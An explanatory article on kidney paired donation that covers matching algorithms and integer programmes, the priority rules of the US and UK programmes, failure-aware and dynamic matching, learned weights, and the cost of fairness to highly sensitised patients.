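# What kidney exchange teaches about aligning automated systems that allocate scarce goods

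## What is kidney exchange, and what does its algorithm decide?

Kidney exchange, which American hospitals also call kidney paired donation, lets patients swap living donors when each has a willing donor whose kidney they cannot accept. Hospitals enter patients and donors into a shared pool, and a computer program periodically searches it and proposes a set of swaps. *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs* (van de Laar, de Heus et al., 2026) lists 27 countries with a national programme. In the United States, exchanges accounted for a fifth of adult living-donor kidney transplants in 2021, and half of those for patients whose antibodies rule out many donors, according to the case report *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*.

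### Why a willing donor may be no use

Kidneys filter waste out of the blood. When they fail, a patient needs either a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood for several hours, several times a week. Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) reports that over 90,000 people were on the American waiting list in 2025 and that most people wait three to five years for a deceased donor. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so a spouse, sibling or friend can offer the other. But *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (Barkel, Colley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 40 per cent of living donors are medically incompatible with their intended recipient.

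Blood type accounts for part of this. Type A tissue carries a marker that the immune systems of type B and type O patients attack, type B tissue carries one that type A and type O patients attack, and type O tissue carries neither. A type O kidney can therefore go to a patient of any blood type, while a type O patient can accept only a type O kidney.

The other obstacle is antibodies against a donor's tissue type, a set of proteins on the surface of cells that differs from person to person. People develop these antibodies through pregnancy, blood transfusion or an earlier transplant. A woman who has had children with her husband may carry antibodies against his tissue, which rules out the donor most likely to come forward. Doctors measure this with a panel reactive antibody (PRA) score, roughly the chance that a patient could not accept a kidney from a random donor of compatible blood type.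 A patient with a score of 95 per cent can accept about one such donor in twenty. Patients near the top of the scale are called highly sensitised and are the hardest to match.

Buying a kidney from a stranger would avoid both obstacles, but most people regard it as unethical and many countries forbid it. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 prohibits the sale of organs, according to Pacific Standard's *Making a Market for Kidneys*. Giving a kidney away is legal. A swap is harder to classify, because each donor gives on condition that somebody else gives in return. American law recognised the practice only in 2007, and Britain's programme became possible only with the Human Tissue Acts of 2004 and 2006. When van de Laar and colleagues published their review in April 2026, Germany still banned paired exchange because of concerns about trafficking, coercion and donors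 who withdraw, though a law to permit it was in preparation.

### Cycles and chains

In kidney exchange, a pair is a patient and their willing donor. The simplest exchange involves two pairs. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, and another has type B blood and a type A donor. Neither donor can give to their own patient, but each may be able to give to the other's. With three pairs, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first. A closed set of swaps like this is called a cycle. Every pair in a cycle gives one kidney and receives one, and no money changes hands.

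Surgeons usually carry out all the operations in a cycle at the same time, because a donor could otherwise back out once their own patient had a kidney, and no contract can bind someone to donate an organ. This makes long cycles impractical. *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (Abraham, Blum and Sandholm, 2007) estimates that a cycle of *k* pairs needs between 3*k* and 6*k* doctors, around 4*k* nurses and almost 2*k* operating rooms, so a three-way swap needs nearly six operating rooms at once. In a long cycle, one patient's illness can also prevent more transplants, since everybody in the cycle may lose theirs. The American government's programme and the British one both limit cycles to three pairs.

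Chains avoid most of this. A chain starts with a non-directed donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger and has no patient of their own. The first recipient's donor gives to a patient in another pair, that patient's donor gives to the next, and so on. The last donor either gives to somebody on the deceased-donor waiting list or waits as a bridge donor, who starts a new stretch of the chain later. Each patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one up, so the operations can happen weeks or months apart. If a donor breaks the promise, the next pair loses the expected kidney but still has its own donor to trade with. By contrast, if the operations in a cycle happen at different times, the pair left waiting might already have given its kidney away.

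Platforms, the organisations that pool pairs from many hospitals and run the matching, still usually cap the length of chains, because the more links a chain has, the more likely it is that one fails and prevents the later ones. Researchers have also disagreed about whether leaving chains open with bridge donors increases the total number of transplants. One group's simulations found that it reduces the total because some bridge donors drop out, while another group's found that it increases the total. Barkel and colleagues report that the two groups attribute the conflict largely to their different modelling set-ups. In practice, the chains seem to help, although the best-known estimate comes from people with a stake in them. *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation*, an account of one platform's methods, credits non-simultaneous chains with raising the number of exchange transplants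 by more than 10 per cent, and the percentage of very highly sensitised patients transplanted by more than 50 per cent.

### A small pool, worked by hand

One execution of the algorithm on the current pool is a match run. It works on a compatibility graph, a network with a point for each pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the first pair's donor can give to the second pair's patient. Take a pool of five pairs with seven arrows:

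- 1 → 2 and 2 → 1
- 2 → 3, 3 → 4 and 4 → 2
- 4 → 5 and 5 → 4

The arrows form only three cycles: a two-way swap between pairs 1 and 2, a three-way swap among pairs 2, 3 and 4, and a two-way swap between pairs 4 and 5. Nobody can give or receive twice, so two cycles that share a pair cannot both go ahead. The best plan uses both two-way swaps, which gives four transplants and leaves pair 3 in the pool for the next run. Someone working by hand might take the three-way swap first because it is the biggest, but that gives only three transplants and leaves pairs 1 and 5 unmatched, because their only possible partners are taken.

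If a non-directed donor whose kidney suits patient 3 joins the pool, patient 3 receives that kidney, both two-way swaps go ahead, and all five patients get kidneys. Pair 3's donor can then give to someone on the waiting list or serve as a bridge donor. The non-directed donor's gift makes two extra transplants possible, compared with one if the kidney had gone straight to the waiting list.

### The same problem as an integer programme

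For a real pool, platforms put this reasoning into an integer programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. The method starts from a list of every cycle and chain that the rules permit. Each one, call it *c*, gets a variable *x(c)*, equal to 1 if the run selects it and 0 if not. It also gets a weight *w(c)*, which is the sum of the weights on its arrows. The problem is then:

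maximise the sum of *w(c)* · *x(c)* over all permitted *c*,

subject to one constraint for every pair and every non-directed donor: the *x(c)* of all the cycles and chains that contain it add up to at most 1.

If every arrow has weight 1, the total is simply the number of transplants. For the five pairs above, before the stranger arrives, the programme reads:

maximise 2·*x*(1,2) + 3·*x*(2,3,4) + 2·*x*(4,5)

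subject to *x*(1,2) + *x*(2,3,4) ≤ 1 (pair 2) and *x*(2,3,4) + *x*(4,5) ≤ 1 (pair 4).

Setting the first and last variables to 1 gives a total of 4, and no permitted choice does better.

*Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Manlove and colleagues, 2016) reports that most working exchanges use the weights to encode priorities and other value judgements about potential transplants, rather than leaving every weight at 1. Suppose a platform's staff give the arrow into pair 3 a weight of 2.5, because patient 3 is highly sensitised and may not get another chance soon. The three-way swap is now worth 4.5 against 4 for the other plan, so the program proposes three transplants instead of four for the same pool. At a weight of exactly 2, the plans tie. An integer program returns only one solution, and Chang and colleagues complain that quirks of the solving software then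 determine which pairs are included.

The algorithm only proposes transplants. Doctors decide which arrows exist, at first by comparing a patient's known antibodies with a donor's tissue type on file. After a match run, a proposed transplant can fall through when laboratories mix actual blood samples, when hospitals review the offer, or when a donor or patient falls ill. Barkel and colleagues report that about 69 per cent of selected transplants in the British programme went ahead between 2019 and 2023. The American government's pilot has had a match success rate of only around a tenth.

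### Why three-way swaps make the problem hard

When a platform permits only two-way swaps, the problem is easy for a computer. The task is to choose as many compatible swaps as possible without using any pair twice. Computer scientists call this maximum matching and have had fast methods for it since the 1960s. The problem is also easy when cycles can be any length. The computer then assigns each patient one donor. A patient can be left with their own donor, at a value of zero, and any such assignment automatically splits into cycles.

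The problem is hard in between, when the limit on cycle length is three or more. Abraham and colleagues proved that deciding whether short cycles can cover a whole pool is then NP-complete. They showed that any method for deciding this would also solve a classic puzzle: given three groups of equal size and a list of allowed trios, choose trios that include everybody exactly once. No one knows a method for such problems that is guaranteed to stay fast as they grow.

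Three-way swaps are worthwhile, at least in small pools. In the same researchers' simulations, pools of 100 patients yielded an average of 40 transplants with only two-way swaps and 53 with cycles of any length. In pools of 10,000, the difference was proportionally much smaller, at about 5,470 against 5,590. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2007), in *Efficient Kidney Exchange*, likewise concluded that adding three-way swaps has a substantial effect and that going beyond three has less. The simulated pools should be treated with some caution, since later work found that the generator used to create them tends to produce pools unlike the real British ones.

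The practical obstacle is the number of possible cycles. A simulated pool of 5,000 patients contained some 360 million two-way and three-way cycles on average, and standard software ran out of memory at 1,000 patients. Abraham and colleagues used column generation, which avoids listing every cycle. The solver starts with a limited selection of cycles and solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which a cycle can be partly selected. From that solution it calculates how much each pair's place in the plan is worth. A cycle left off the list can improve the plan only if its weight exceeds the combined values of its pairs. The solver looks for such cycles, adds them and repeats until none remain. If any cycles are still partly selected, it branches, trying one of them first as selected and then as rejected.

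The five-pair pool shows why this saves work. Suppose the solver begins with the two two-way swaps and sets a price of 2 for pair 2, 2 for pair 4 and 0 for the rest. The three-way swap has a weight of 3, but the prices of its pairs add up to 4, so adding it cannot improve the plan. The solver has proved its plan optimal without including that swap. Other prices are possible at that stage, and with some of them the solver would add the swap, solve again and reach the same plan. With refinements of this kind, the team handled pools of 10,000 patients on a 2007 desktop computer.

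The number of possible chains grows even faster than the number of possible cycles. Instead of using one variable for each possible chain, Dickerson and colleagues' model uses one for each arrow at each position in a chain, such as "3 → 4 as the second link". Many chains share the same few variables, so the model stays small even when the cap on chain length is above ten. Actual pools are also modest in size, and every British match run up to October 2014 took under a second to solve. Once someone has defined what makes a plan best, finding the best plan for a pool of today's size is a solved problem.

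### From a proposal to national programmes

The idea of swapping donors may go back to 1970, but the surgeon Felix Rapaport first published it in 1986. South Korean doctors carried out the first exchanges in 1991, and Swiss doctors followed in 1999. The first recorded American exchange took place at Rhode Island Hospital on 3 October 2000, according to Veale and Hil's *The National Kidney Registry*. South Korea later used exchange much less, as treatments that lower a patient's antibodies improved. It may be returning there. *Kidney exchange may (re)emerge in Korea* (Roth, 2026) relays one centre's report of six two-way swaps between 2022 and 2025.

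Alvin Roth, the economist who wrote that post, worked with Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver on the first formal designs for choosing exchanges by algorithm, published in 2004 and 2005. The Netherlands opened the first national programme in 2004. In 2007 the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a platform founded in Toledo, Ohio, began the first non-simultaneous chain, with Matt Jones as the non-directed donor and Ron Bunnell as the first bridge donor, as Roth (2026) recalls in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary*. The chain had produced ten transplants over eight months by the time the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported it in 2009.

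The American government moved more slowly. The board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), the national transplant system run by the contractor UNOS, approved a pilot exchange in June 2008, and the first match run was on 27 October 2010. The board admitted non-directed donors and chains the following month, according to an OPTN policy proposal. By the end of 2020 the pilot had produced 366 transplants, according to *A Decennial Summary of the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Gauntt and Toll, 2022). The privately run National Kidney Registry (NKR) arranged its first transplants in 2008 and had already reached 389 by the end of 2011, according to *The NKR 175 Transplants in One Year* (2011). The government's programme never became the single national pool that economists had imagined, and American hospitals still choose among the NKR, the Alliance, the UNOS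 programme and in-house swaps.

Other countries usually have one national platform, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do, and some pool their pairs across borders. The five Nordic countries share an exchange through Scandiatransplant, their joint organ-sharing body. Spain, Portugal and Italy work together, as do the Czech Republic, Austria and Israel. Roth (2026) reports in *Towards EU-wide international kidney exchange (another step forward)* that the European Parliament voted in November 2026 for changes to the EU's organ transplant directive, with 584 of 660 in favour. The changes require the European Commission only to assess whether a Europe-wide kidney exchange is feasible, within two years of the directive's entry into force, so the exchange itself may never be created.

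If it does come, somebody will have to choose what its match runs maximise. In the five-pair pool, a single weight can reduce the number of transplants from four to three. Hospitals and governments will react to whatever rule they get, perhaps by withholding the pairs the pool most needs. Patients who are passed over will want to know who, apart from the operator, can check that the program followed its published rule. Existing platforms have handled these questions differently for some twenty years, and anyone building a system to allocate a scarce good faces the same choices, whether it uses a fixed rule or an AI model.

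## What should the algorithm maximise?

An algorithm that maximises transplants can count those in today's plan, those that surgeons go on to perform, or those that the pool will yield over several years. The best plan by one of these measures can be poor by another. Weights that favour some patients complicate the choice further. The American and British national programmes have both published their objectives in full, and the two differ considerably.

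### Points in America, a strict order in Britain

In the American government's pilot, every possible transplant starts with 100 points and earns more for features of the patient, the patient's own donor and the match. The algorithm then looks for the set of exchanges with the highest total. OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) sets out the values that took effect that October. The main ones are:

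| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Each day the patient has been in the programme | 0.07 |
| Patient's PRA score of 80–84 / 95 / 98 / 100 | 125 / 500 / 1,250 / 2,000 |
| Patient's blood type AB / A / B / O | 0 / 25 / 50 / 100 |
| Own donor's blood type O / B / A / AB | 0 / 100 / 250 / 500 |
| Patient registered as a child | 100 |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 |
| Earlier blood test with this donor was acceptable | 75 |
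| Patient and new donor registered at the same hospital | 75 |
| Perfect tissue match | 10 |
| Patient's donor gave a kidney, but the patient never got one | 1,000,000 |

A transplant for a type O patient with a PRA score of 100 and a type A donor adds 2,450 points. A transplant for a type A patient with no antibodies and a type O donor adds 125. One transplant for the hard-to-match patient therefore outweighs nineteen for easy-to-match patients. Waiting time counts for little. Patients earn about 26 points for each year in the programme, so it would take 78 years of waiting to earn the points that a patient with a PRA score of 100 receives for that score on the first day.

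The million-point bonus is in effect an absolute priority. Excluding points for waiting time, no other match can earn much more than 3,100 points, and a typical run in 2015 included about 260 patients. The points for all the other transplants in a run could therefore not add up to a million.

Nobody could tell what a table of priority points would do just by reading it, so UNOS staff re-ran 136 past match runs under 24 versions. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* (Woodbury and Stewart, 2015), the proposal for the new table, reports the results. Removing the old table's 200 points for a perfect tissue match resulted in only three fewer such matches. One scale gave the most sensitised patients over 10,000 points and produced nearly the same matches as the scale that stops at 2,000. Points cannot create a compatible donor, so they can only affect the choice between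 plans that are already possible.

The new table has not had much measurable effect either. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (Booker, Leishman and colleagues, 2021) compared its first four and a half months with the same period a year earlier. Matches fell from 181 to 141 and the match rate rose from 3.97 to 4.68 per cent, but none of the changes in match rates for particular groups was statistically significant. The period was short and the pool small, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest effect.

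Other platforms weigh the same features differently. The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation's *Scoring Rubric* (2022) gives 10 points for any PRA score of 80 or more and 6 for a perfect tissue match. The government's pilot gives 2,000 points for a PRA score of 100 and 10 for a perfect tissue match.

Britain does not add everything into one total. NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy of the public body that runs the British scheme, lists five goals in strict order. A later goal matters only among plans that tie on all the earlier ones:

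1. as many two-way exchanges as possible, including three-way exchanges with a two-way exchange inside them;
2. as many transplants as possible;
3. as few three-way exchanges as possible;
4. as many as possible of those three-way exchanges with a two-way exchange inside;
5. the highest total match score.

The score, which is used only to break ties, gives 50 points for every earlier run the patient has been in, up to 50 for sensitisation, up to 15 for tissue match and 3 if the donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. Runs are quarterly, so three months of waiting adds as many points as the maximum for sensitisation. Two earlier runs are worth more than all the other factors combined.

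With a strict order of criteria, a committee doesn't have to decide how many points a child or a rare blood type is worth, but it also can't accept a small loss on one criterion for a large gain on a lower one. Take six pairs, A to F, where A, B and C can form a three-way cycle, D, E and F can form another, and A and D can swap with each other. Under the British list, the algorithm picks the swap between A and D, because it is a two-way exchange and neither three-way cycle contains one. That gives two transplants where six were possible. The example is contrived, and three-transplant exchanges are common in practice. According to NHSBT (2020), the February 2020 run proposed 95 transplants, in 25 exchanges of three and 10 of two.

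### Most planned transplants never happen

All of these objectives score a plan before it is known which of its transplants will go ahead. The American pilot made more than 4,000 match offers to achieve 366 transplants. Gauntt and Toll put its success rate since 2016 at around 10 per cent, and half of the matches it found were in three-way exchanges.

Leishman, Formica and colleagues (2013), in *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)*, looked at what went wrong in the programme's first two years. Of 610 patients, 212 matched at least once and 27 received a transplant. Hospitals declined 444 of 478 offers, 53 per cent of them because another transplant in the same exchange had fallen through. Of the other refusals, 36 per cent were due to antibodies against the donor, 10 per cent to someone having joined another exchange, 10 per cent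 to illness or unavailability, and the rest to reasons that included the size and function of the kidney.

The length of an exchange affects how many of its planned transplants are likely to happen. Suppose each planned transplant passes its final checks with probability *p*, independently of the others. A two-way swap goes ahead only if both transplants pass, so it yields 2*p*² transplants on average. A three-way cycle needs all three to pass and yields 3*p*³. If a chain stops partway, the earlier transplants still go ahead. Its first transplant happens with probability *p*, its second with probability *p*² and its third with probability *p*³, so three steps yield *p* + *p*² + *p*³ on average.

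| *p* | Two-way swap | Three-way cycle | Three-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 2/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 2.19 | 2.44 |

The three-way cycle is expected to produce more transplants than the swap only if 3*p*³ is greater than 2*p*², which means *p* must be above 2/3. Counting planned transplants gives the cycle 3 and the swap 2 whatever *p* is. At *p* = 0.3, the cycle is expected to produce less than half as many transplants as the swap.

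The same calculation can change the result for the five-pair pool from the previous section. Before allowing for failure, the extra weight for patient 3 made the three-way swap worth 4.5, against 4 for the two two-way swaps. With the chance of failure included, those values become 4.5*p*³ and 4*p*², so the three-way swap scores higher only if *p* is above 8/9.

It also explains part of the British list. If a three-way exchange has a two-way exchange inside it, hospitals can fall back on the smaller one when the third pair drops out. On the same assumptions, this adds 2*p*²(1 − *p*²) to the yield, which makes the total higher than that of a two-way swap alone at every value of *p*. The British preference for a plain two-way swap over a plain three-way cycle is harder to justify by expected transplants, though simpler logistics may be a good enough reason. About 69 per cent of selected British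 transplants go ahead, short of NHSBT's (2019) ambition of 75 per cent of matched donors. If all those transplants had been in two-way swaps, *p* would be about 0.83, well above the point where three-way cycles start to do better.

Platforms can also raise *p*. Gauntt and Toll found that the American success rate rose just after the pilot introduced reminder emails about screening donors in advance and changed its rules on tissue testing. British staff do a preliminary matching run for donors with medical complications, so that hospitals can rule out unsuitable matches before the real run. An objective that treats *p* as fixed leaves out these improvements, which may be cheaper than a better algorithm.

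### Putting the odds into the objective

In *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange*, Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2019) proposed that the algorithm should maximise expected transplants directly. They maintained the pilot's matching software and had its records. Their method gives each arrow a probability of success as well as a weight. A cycle's value is the sum of its weights times the product of its probabilities, and a chain's value is the sum of what each step is expected to add. Lowering the weights on risky arrows would not give the same result, because the harm a risky arrow does depends on the other transplants in its cycle, so the researchers had to build a new solver.

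They also proved that, in large pools of hard-to-match patients that include non-directed donors, the loss from plain counting grows in proportion to the size of the pool. The proof uses a small pattern that recurs throughout such pools. One non-directed donor can start a chain of five transplants. Another can give either to a patient outside that chain or to the third patient in it. Plain counting selects the chain of five plus the separate gift, for six planned transplants. The alternative is to stop the first chain after two transplants and have the second donor start a chain with the remaining three patients, for five planned transplants. At *p* = 0.3, the plan for six yields 0.73 transplants on average and the plan for five yields 0.81, because long chains are rarely completed.

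The team then tested the method on 161 of the pilot's match runs from 2010 to 2014. They set *p* at 0.3, based on how often blood tests between matched patients and donors came back clear. The expected number of transplants per run rose from 0.52 to 0.67. In another test they assumed that a quarter of the arrows were fairly safe and the rest were likely to fail, and the figure rose from 0.51 to 1.89. That larger gain deserves caution because the researchers drew the probabilities at random and gave the program the exact values, so it measures the benefit of knowing the odds almost perfectly.

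Rough estimates of the probability of success are often good enough, as long as they fall on the correct side of two-thirds. When the true probability was 0.3, the program lost nothing by assuming any value from 0.1 to 0.6. When it was 0.9 and the program assumed 0.5, it lost an average of 0.63 transplants because it avoided three-way cycles that would have worked. Underestimating the success rate therefore risks losing more transplants on a platform with Britain's success rate than in the American pilot.

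A failure probability is a medical estimate, but using it in the objective affects who gets priority. In the Alliance's data, blood tests ruled out half of the planned transplants for patients with PRA scores above 75, compared with one in twenty for the least sensitised patients. In simulations with those rates, highly sensitised patients received 15 to 40 per cent fewer transplants under failure-aware matching than under matching that only counted planned transplants, unless the platform gave them extra weight. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge that some might think it unethical to use very different probabilities for different patients, and suggest setting all the probabilities equal in that case.

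Maximising the average is also a choice, and *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020) considers two alternatives. One is to guard against the worst case, which is little help because the worst case is often that every transplant fails. The other is to maximise the average over only the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. A platform that chose it would give up some transplants on average to have fewer runs that produce almost none.

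### Matching now or waiting

The number of transplants also depends on when the program runs. Suppose that pairs 2, 3 and 4 of the five-pair pool register in March, and pairs 1 and 5 in April. A run in March produces three transplants through the three-way swap, but leaves the later pairs without partners. Waiting until April allows four transplants, or only two if pair 4 drops out in the meantime.

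Platforms match patients on very different schedules. The American pilot began with monthly runs, moved to weekly ones and by 2015 was running twice a week. Britain runs its program four times a year, and the NKR searches for matches whenever its pool changes. Competition probably explains some of the difference, since a slow American platform can lose its easiest-to-match patients to a faster one. A national scheme with no rivals has less reason to run often.

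Programmes can lose patients by waiting, even without rivals. Of the first 610 patients in the American pilot, 192 left for reasons other than a transplant through the programme. From this, Dickerson and colleagues estimated a departure rate of about 0.35 per cent a week, or between 4 and 5 per cent over the three months between British matching runs. They calculated this as if every patient had joined in the first week, so the true rate was probably higher. But some of those who left had received a kidney elsewhere, which is no loss to the patient.

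A program can also decide case by case which pairs to hold back. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012), in *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*, did this with potentials, which estimate what each type of pair would be worth to the pool if it stayed. The program subtracts the pairs' potentials from the value of their exchange. Suppose that, based on past data, pairs like 2 and 4 have potentials of two future transplants each and pairs like 3 have a potential of zero. The three-way swap is then worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the program leaves all three pairs in the pool. Now suppose that pairs like 2 and 4 often fall ill while they wait, which lowers their potentials to 1 each. The swap is then worth +1 and goes ahead. In the researchers' experiments, potentials learned from data led to more matched patients than the usual practice of treating each run as if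 it were the last.

### Should people choose the weights, or only the goal?

A computer can estimate potentials and failure probabilities better than a committee can. Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) built *FutureMatch* on that idea. Experts state a high-level goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible in total. The system then uses records of every American living-donor kidney transplant since 1987 to estimate how good each possible match would be. It learns potentials by simulation, combines everything into weights, and runs an ordinary match with them. Webster's (2018) course slides on the work list three goals that the researchers tested: the most transplants, the most transplants with extra weight for hard-to-match patients, and the most years of life from the transplanted kidneys.

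On data from a working exchange, the learned weights did better than ordinary matching on the chosen goal. When that goal favoured hard-to-match patients, they also did better on plain efficiency, because looking ahead gained more transplants than the extra weight for those patients lost. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) has since applied learned potentials to donor hearts.

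There is a strong case for having people choose the goal and a system learn the weights. Doctors and patients can argue sensibly about whether to aim for more transplants or longer-lasting ones, but hardly anyone can say whether an AB donor should get 500 points or 400. The American record suggests that committees guess badly. They gave 200 points to tissue matches, with almost no effect. Their table also dated from 2006, and the replacement the board approved in 2015 did not take effect until 2019. A system that learns its weights could update them as the pool changes while the goal stayed the same.

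The committee that wrote the American points table considered this approach in 2015, along with failure-aware and forward-looking matching, but put it off. It wanted more time to weigh the costs and benefits, and it did not yet know how to write a policy that would explain to patients, with full transparency, how the system ranked them. Anyone can look up how many points a PRA score of 98 earns in the present table, although they can't tell from it who will be matched. Learned weights might produce better results but still leave patients without a usable explanation of why they were passed over.

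The distinction between goals and weights is also less clear than it looks. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, argue that the moral decision is hard to separate from the computational one. For example, a program that uses potentials can learn to hold back type O donors because many future patients could use their kidneys, which makes today's patients wait for the sake of people who have not yet registered. The goal of "the most transplants over time" implies that policy, but the experts who chose the goal may never have considered it.

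A model trained on old records can also fail in practice because hospitals respond to new rules, as Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. After a 2018 change gave higher priority to American heart patients on a certain balloon pump, the share of patients on the pump more than tripled. Hand-written points have the same problem, but a committee can at least see which number people are exploiting.

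Perhaps the best objection to fixing the goal first and leaving the rest to the computer is that people often find out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up. The American committee liked the idea of guaranteeing matches within a single hospital, partly as a way to attract hospitals to the programme. When the re-runs showed that this would reduce the total from 890 matches to 852, it settled for a small bonus for same-hospital matches instead. If the committee had fixed the goal first, it would have had to decide how much a same-hospital match was worth before it knew how much the total would fall. Experts could still use a system like FutureMatch, provided they try several goals and look at who gains and loses under each before choosing.

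## What does fairness to hard-to-match patients cost?

When a program only counts transplants, a highly sensitised patient's transplant counts as much as anyone else's. These patients still lose out because few arrows in the compatibility graph point to them. They appear in few cycles, and when one of those cycles conflicts with a bigger one, the program chooses the bigger one. Easy-to-match patients get kidneys and leave, while the others remain. *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2014) reported that roughly 60 per cent of patients in the American government's exchange were highly sensitised (a PRA score of at least 80), compared with about 17 per cent of adults on the waiting list for deceased-donor kidneys. Some of that difference arises because antibodies are a common reason for joining an exchange. But when the program gave highly sensitised patients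 no extra weight, they received only about three in ten of the planned transplants.

### Priority is free with two-way swaps

A platform that allows only two-way swaps can favour hard-to-match patients without losing any transplants. *Pairwise kidney exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2005) describes a priority mechanism that does this. Staff rank all the patients, and the program goes down the list, reserving a place for each patient it can include alongside everyone who already has one. Whatever the ranking, the final plan contains the most transplants possible with two-way swaps.

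To see why, suppose that a plan with as many swaps as possible leaves out patient X, who could swap with patient Y. Y must already be swapping with another patient, Z, because otherwise the plan could have included one more swap. If X replaces Z as Y's partner, X gets a kidney, Z no longer does, and the total stays the same.

A similar argument works for a whole list of promises. Suppose plan P keeps every promise and plan M is as large as possible, and we draw both on the same graph. Each pair is in at most one swap per plan, so the swaps form separate strings and loops in which swaps from P and M alternate. If M is larger than P, at least one string begins and ends with a swap from M. If we replace P's swaps along that string with M's, everyone on it who had a kidney under P still gets one, and so do the two patients at its ends. Repeating this makes P as large as M without breaking a promise.

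A higher-ranked patient can therefore displace one lower-ranked patient, but never two. The mechanism is also strategyproof for patients, who gain nothing by hiding a willing donor or refusing a compatible kidney because either would only reduce the number of people they could swap with. These results assume that all compatible kidneys are equally good, as many American surgeons believed at the time. European doctors tended to think that a closer tissue match made a kidney last longer.

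New England's exchange adopted a version of the mechanism in 2004. Tsukamoto (2026), in *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences*, lists France, Italy, Sweden and India among the countries where simple two-way exchange is still relevant, and asks what other rules such a programme could use. The paper requires four things of a rule:

- it serves as many patients as possible;
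- no pair gains by misreporting what it would accept;
- a patient who brings an additional donor never does worse;
- if some matched pairs have their operations and leave, running the rule again on the remaining pairs gives them the same result.

The last condition matters because hospitals spread the operations over days or weeks, and a patient could reasonably complain if a second run would have included them. Tsukamoto proved that every rule with all four properties closely resembles the priority mechanism. The theorem covers rules that always choose the same patients from a given pool, so it does not apply to lotteries. Without a lottery, a two-way programme with all four properties must use some kind of priority list, and its designers mainly have to decide who goes at the top.

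### Three-way swaps create a conflict

Roth and colleagues also gave an example of how the result fails when larger exchanges are possible. The pool has four pairs and five arrows:

- 1 → 4 and 4 → 1
- 1 → 3, 3 → 2 and 2 → 1

Suppose patient 4 is highly sensitised and can accept a kidney only from pair 1's donor. The programme can choose a three-way swap among pairs 1, 2 and 3, which gives three transplants, or a two-way swap between pairs 1 and 4, which gives two. It can't choose both because both include pair 1. Serving patient 4 therefore means one fewer transplant. If pair 1 had instead been in a two-way swap with pair 2, moving it to pair 4 would leave only pair 2 without a partner, and the total would stay the same. *Conflicting objectives in kidney exchange* (Kratz, 2024) likewise finds no conflict between prioritising certain patients and maximising transplants in programmes limited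 to two-way swaps, but a possible conflict in some programmes with longer cycles or chains.

Chang and colleagues proved that if a pool allows two-way and three-way cycles, the program can include any patient who belongs to at least one such cycle and lose no more than three transplants overall. In the worst case, the patient needs two partners who are each in a different planned three-way cycle, so the program gives up six planned transplants and gains three.

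### The price of fairness in theory and in real pools

The price of fairness is the share of transplants that a platform gives up in order to satisfy a fairness rule:

price of fairness = (transplants in the largest plan − transplants in the fair plan) ÷ transplants in the largest plan

In the four-pair pool, the price of fairness is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or one third. A platform that uses points can calculate it in points instead.

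Dickerson and colleagues studied two fairness rules. Under strict priority, the program finds the largest number of highly sensitised patients that any plan could serve, then picks the plan with the most transplants among those that reach this number. A softer version requires only a set fraction of that number. The second rule multiplies the weight of every arrow into a highly sensitised patient by 1 + β. In the four-pair pool, the two-way swap is then worth 2 + β and the three-way swap is worth 3, so the program serves patient 4 once β is above 1. Multiplied weights work with existing software, but strict priority puts a condition on the plan as a whole, which makes it much harder for the solver to leave most cycles off its list.

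The researchers proved that, in very large pools without chains, even strict priority for highly sensitised patients reduces the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6 per cent. With American blood types, the limit is about 1.5 per cent. Nearly all the highly sensitised patients whom the largest plan can't include have type O blood and a type AB donor. They need the kidneys in greatest demand and offer the ones that fewest people can use. Including each of them means one fewer transplant, but there are few of them. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh and Dickerson, 2017) added non-directed donors to the same model. The limit did not rise, and the loss fell to zero once there was more than one such donor for every eight pairs.

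Real pools do not fit the model well. The proof assumes that fewer than 40 per cent of patients are highly sensitised, but in the American pool about 60 per cent were. That pool also had no more than a couple of hundred pairs at a time. When Dickerson and colleagues applied strict priority to the pool's first 73 match runs, from October 2010 to August 2013, the planned number of transplants fell by an average of 0.55 per run, or 4.1 per cent. About half of the runs lost nothing, but the worst lost a third of its transplants. With multiplied weights, the average plan had between 9.3 and 9.9 transplants, including between 2.9 and 3.8 for highly sensitised patients, depending on β.

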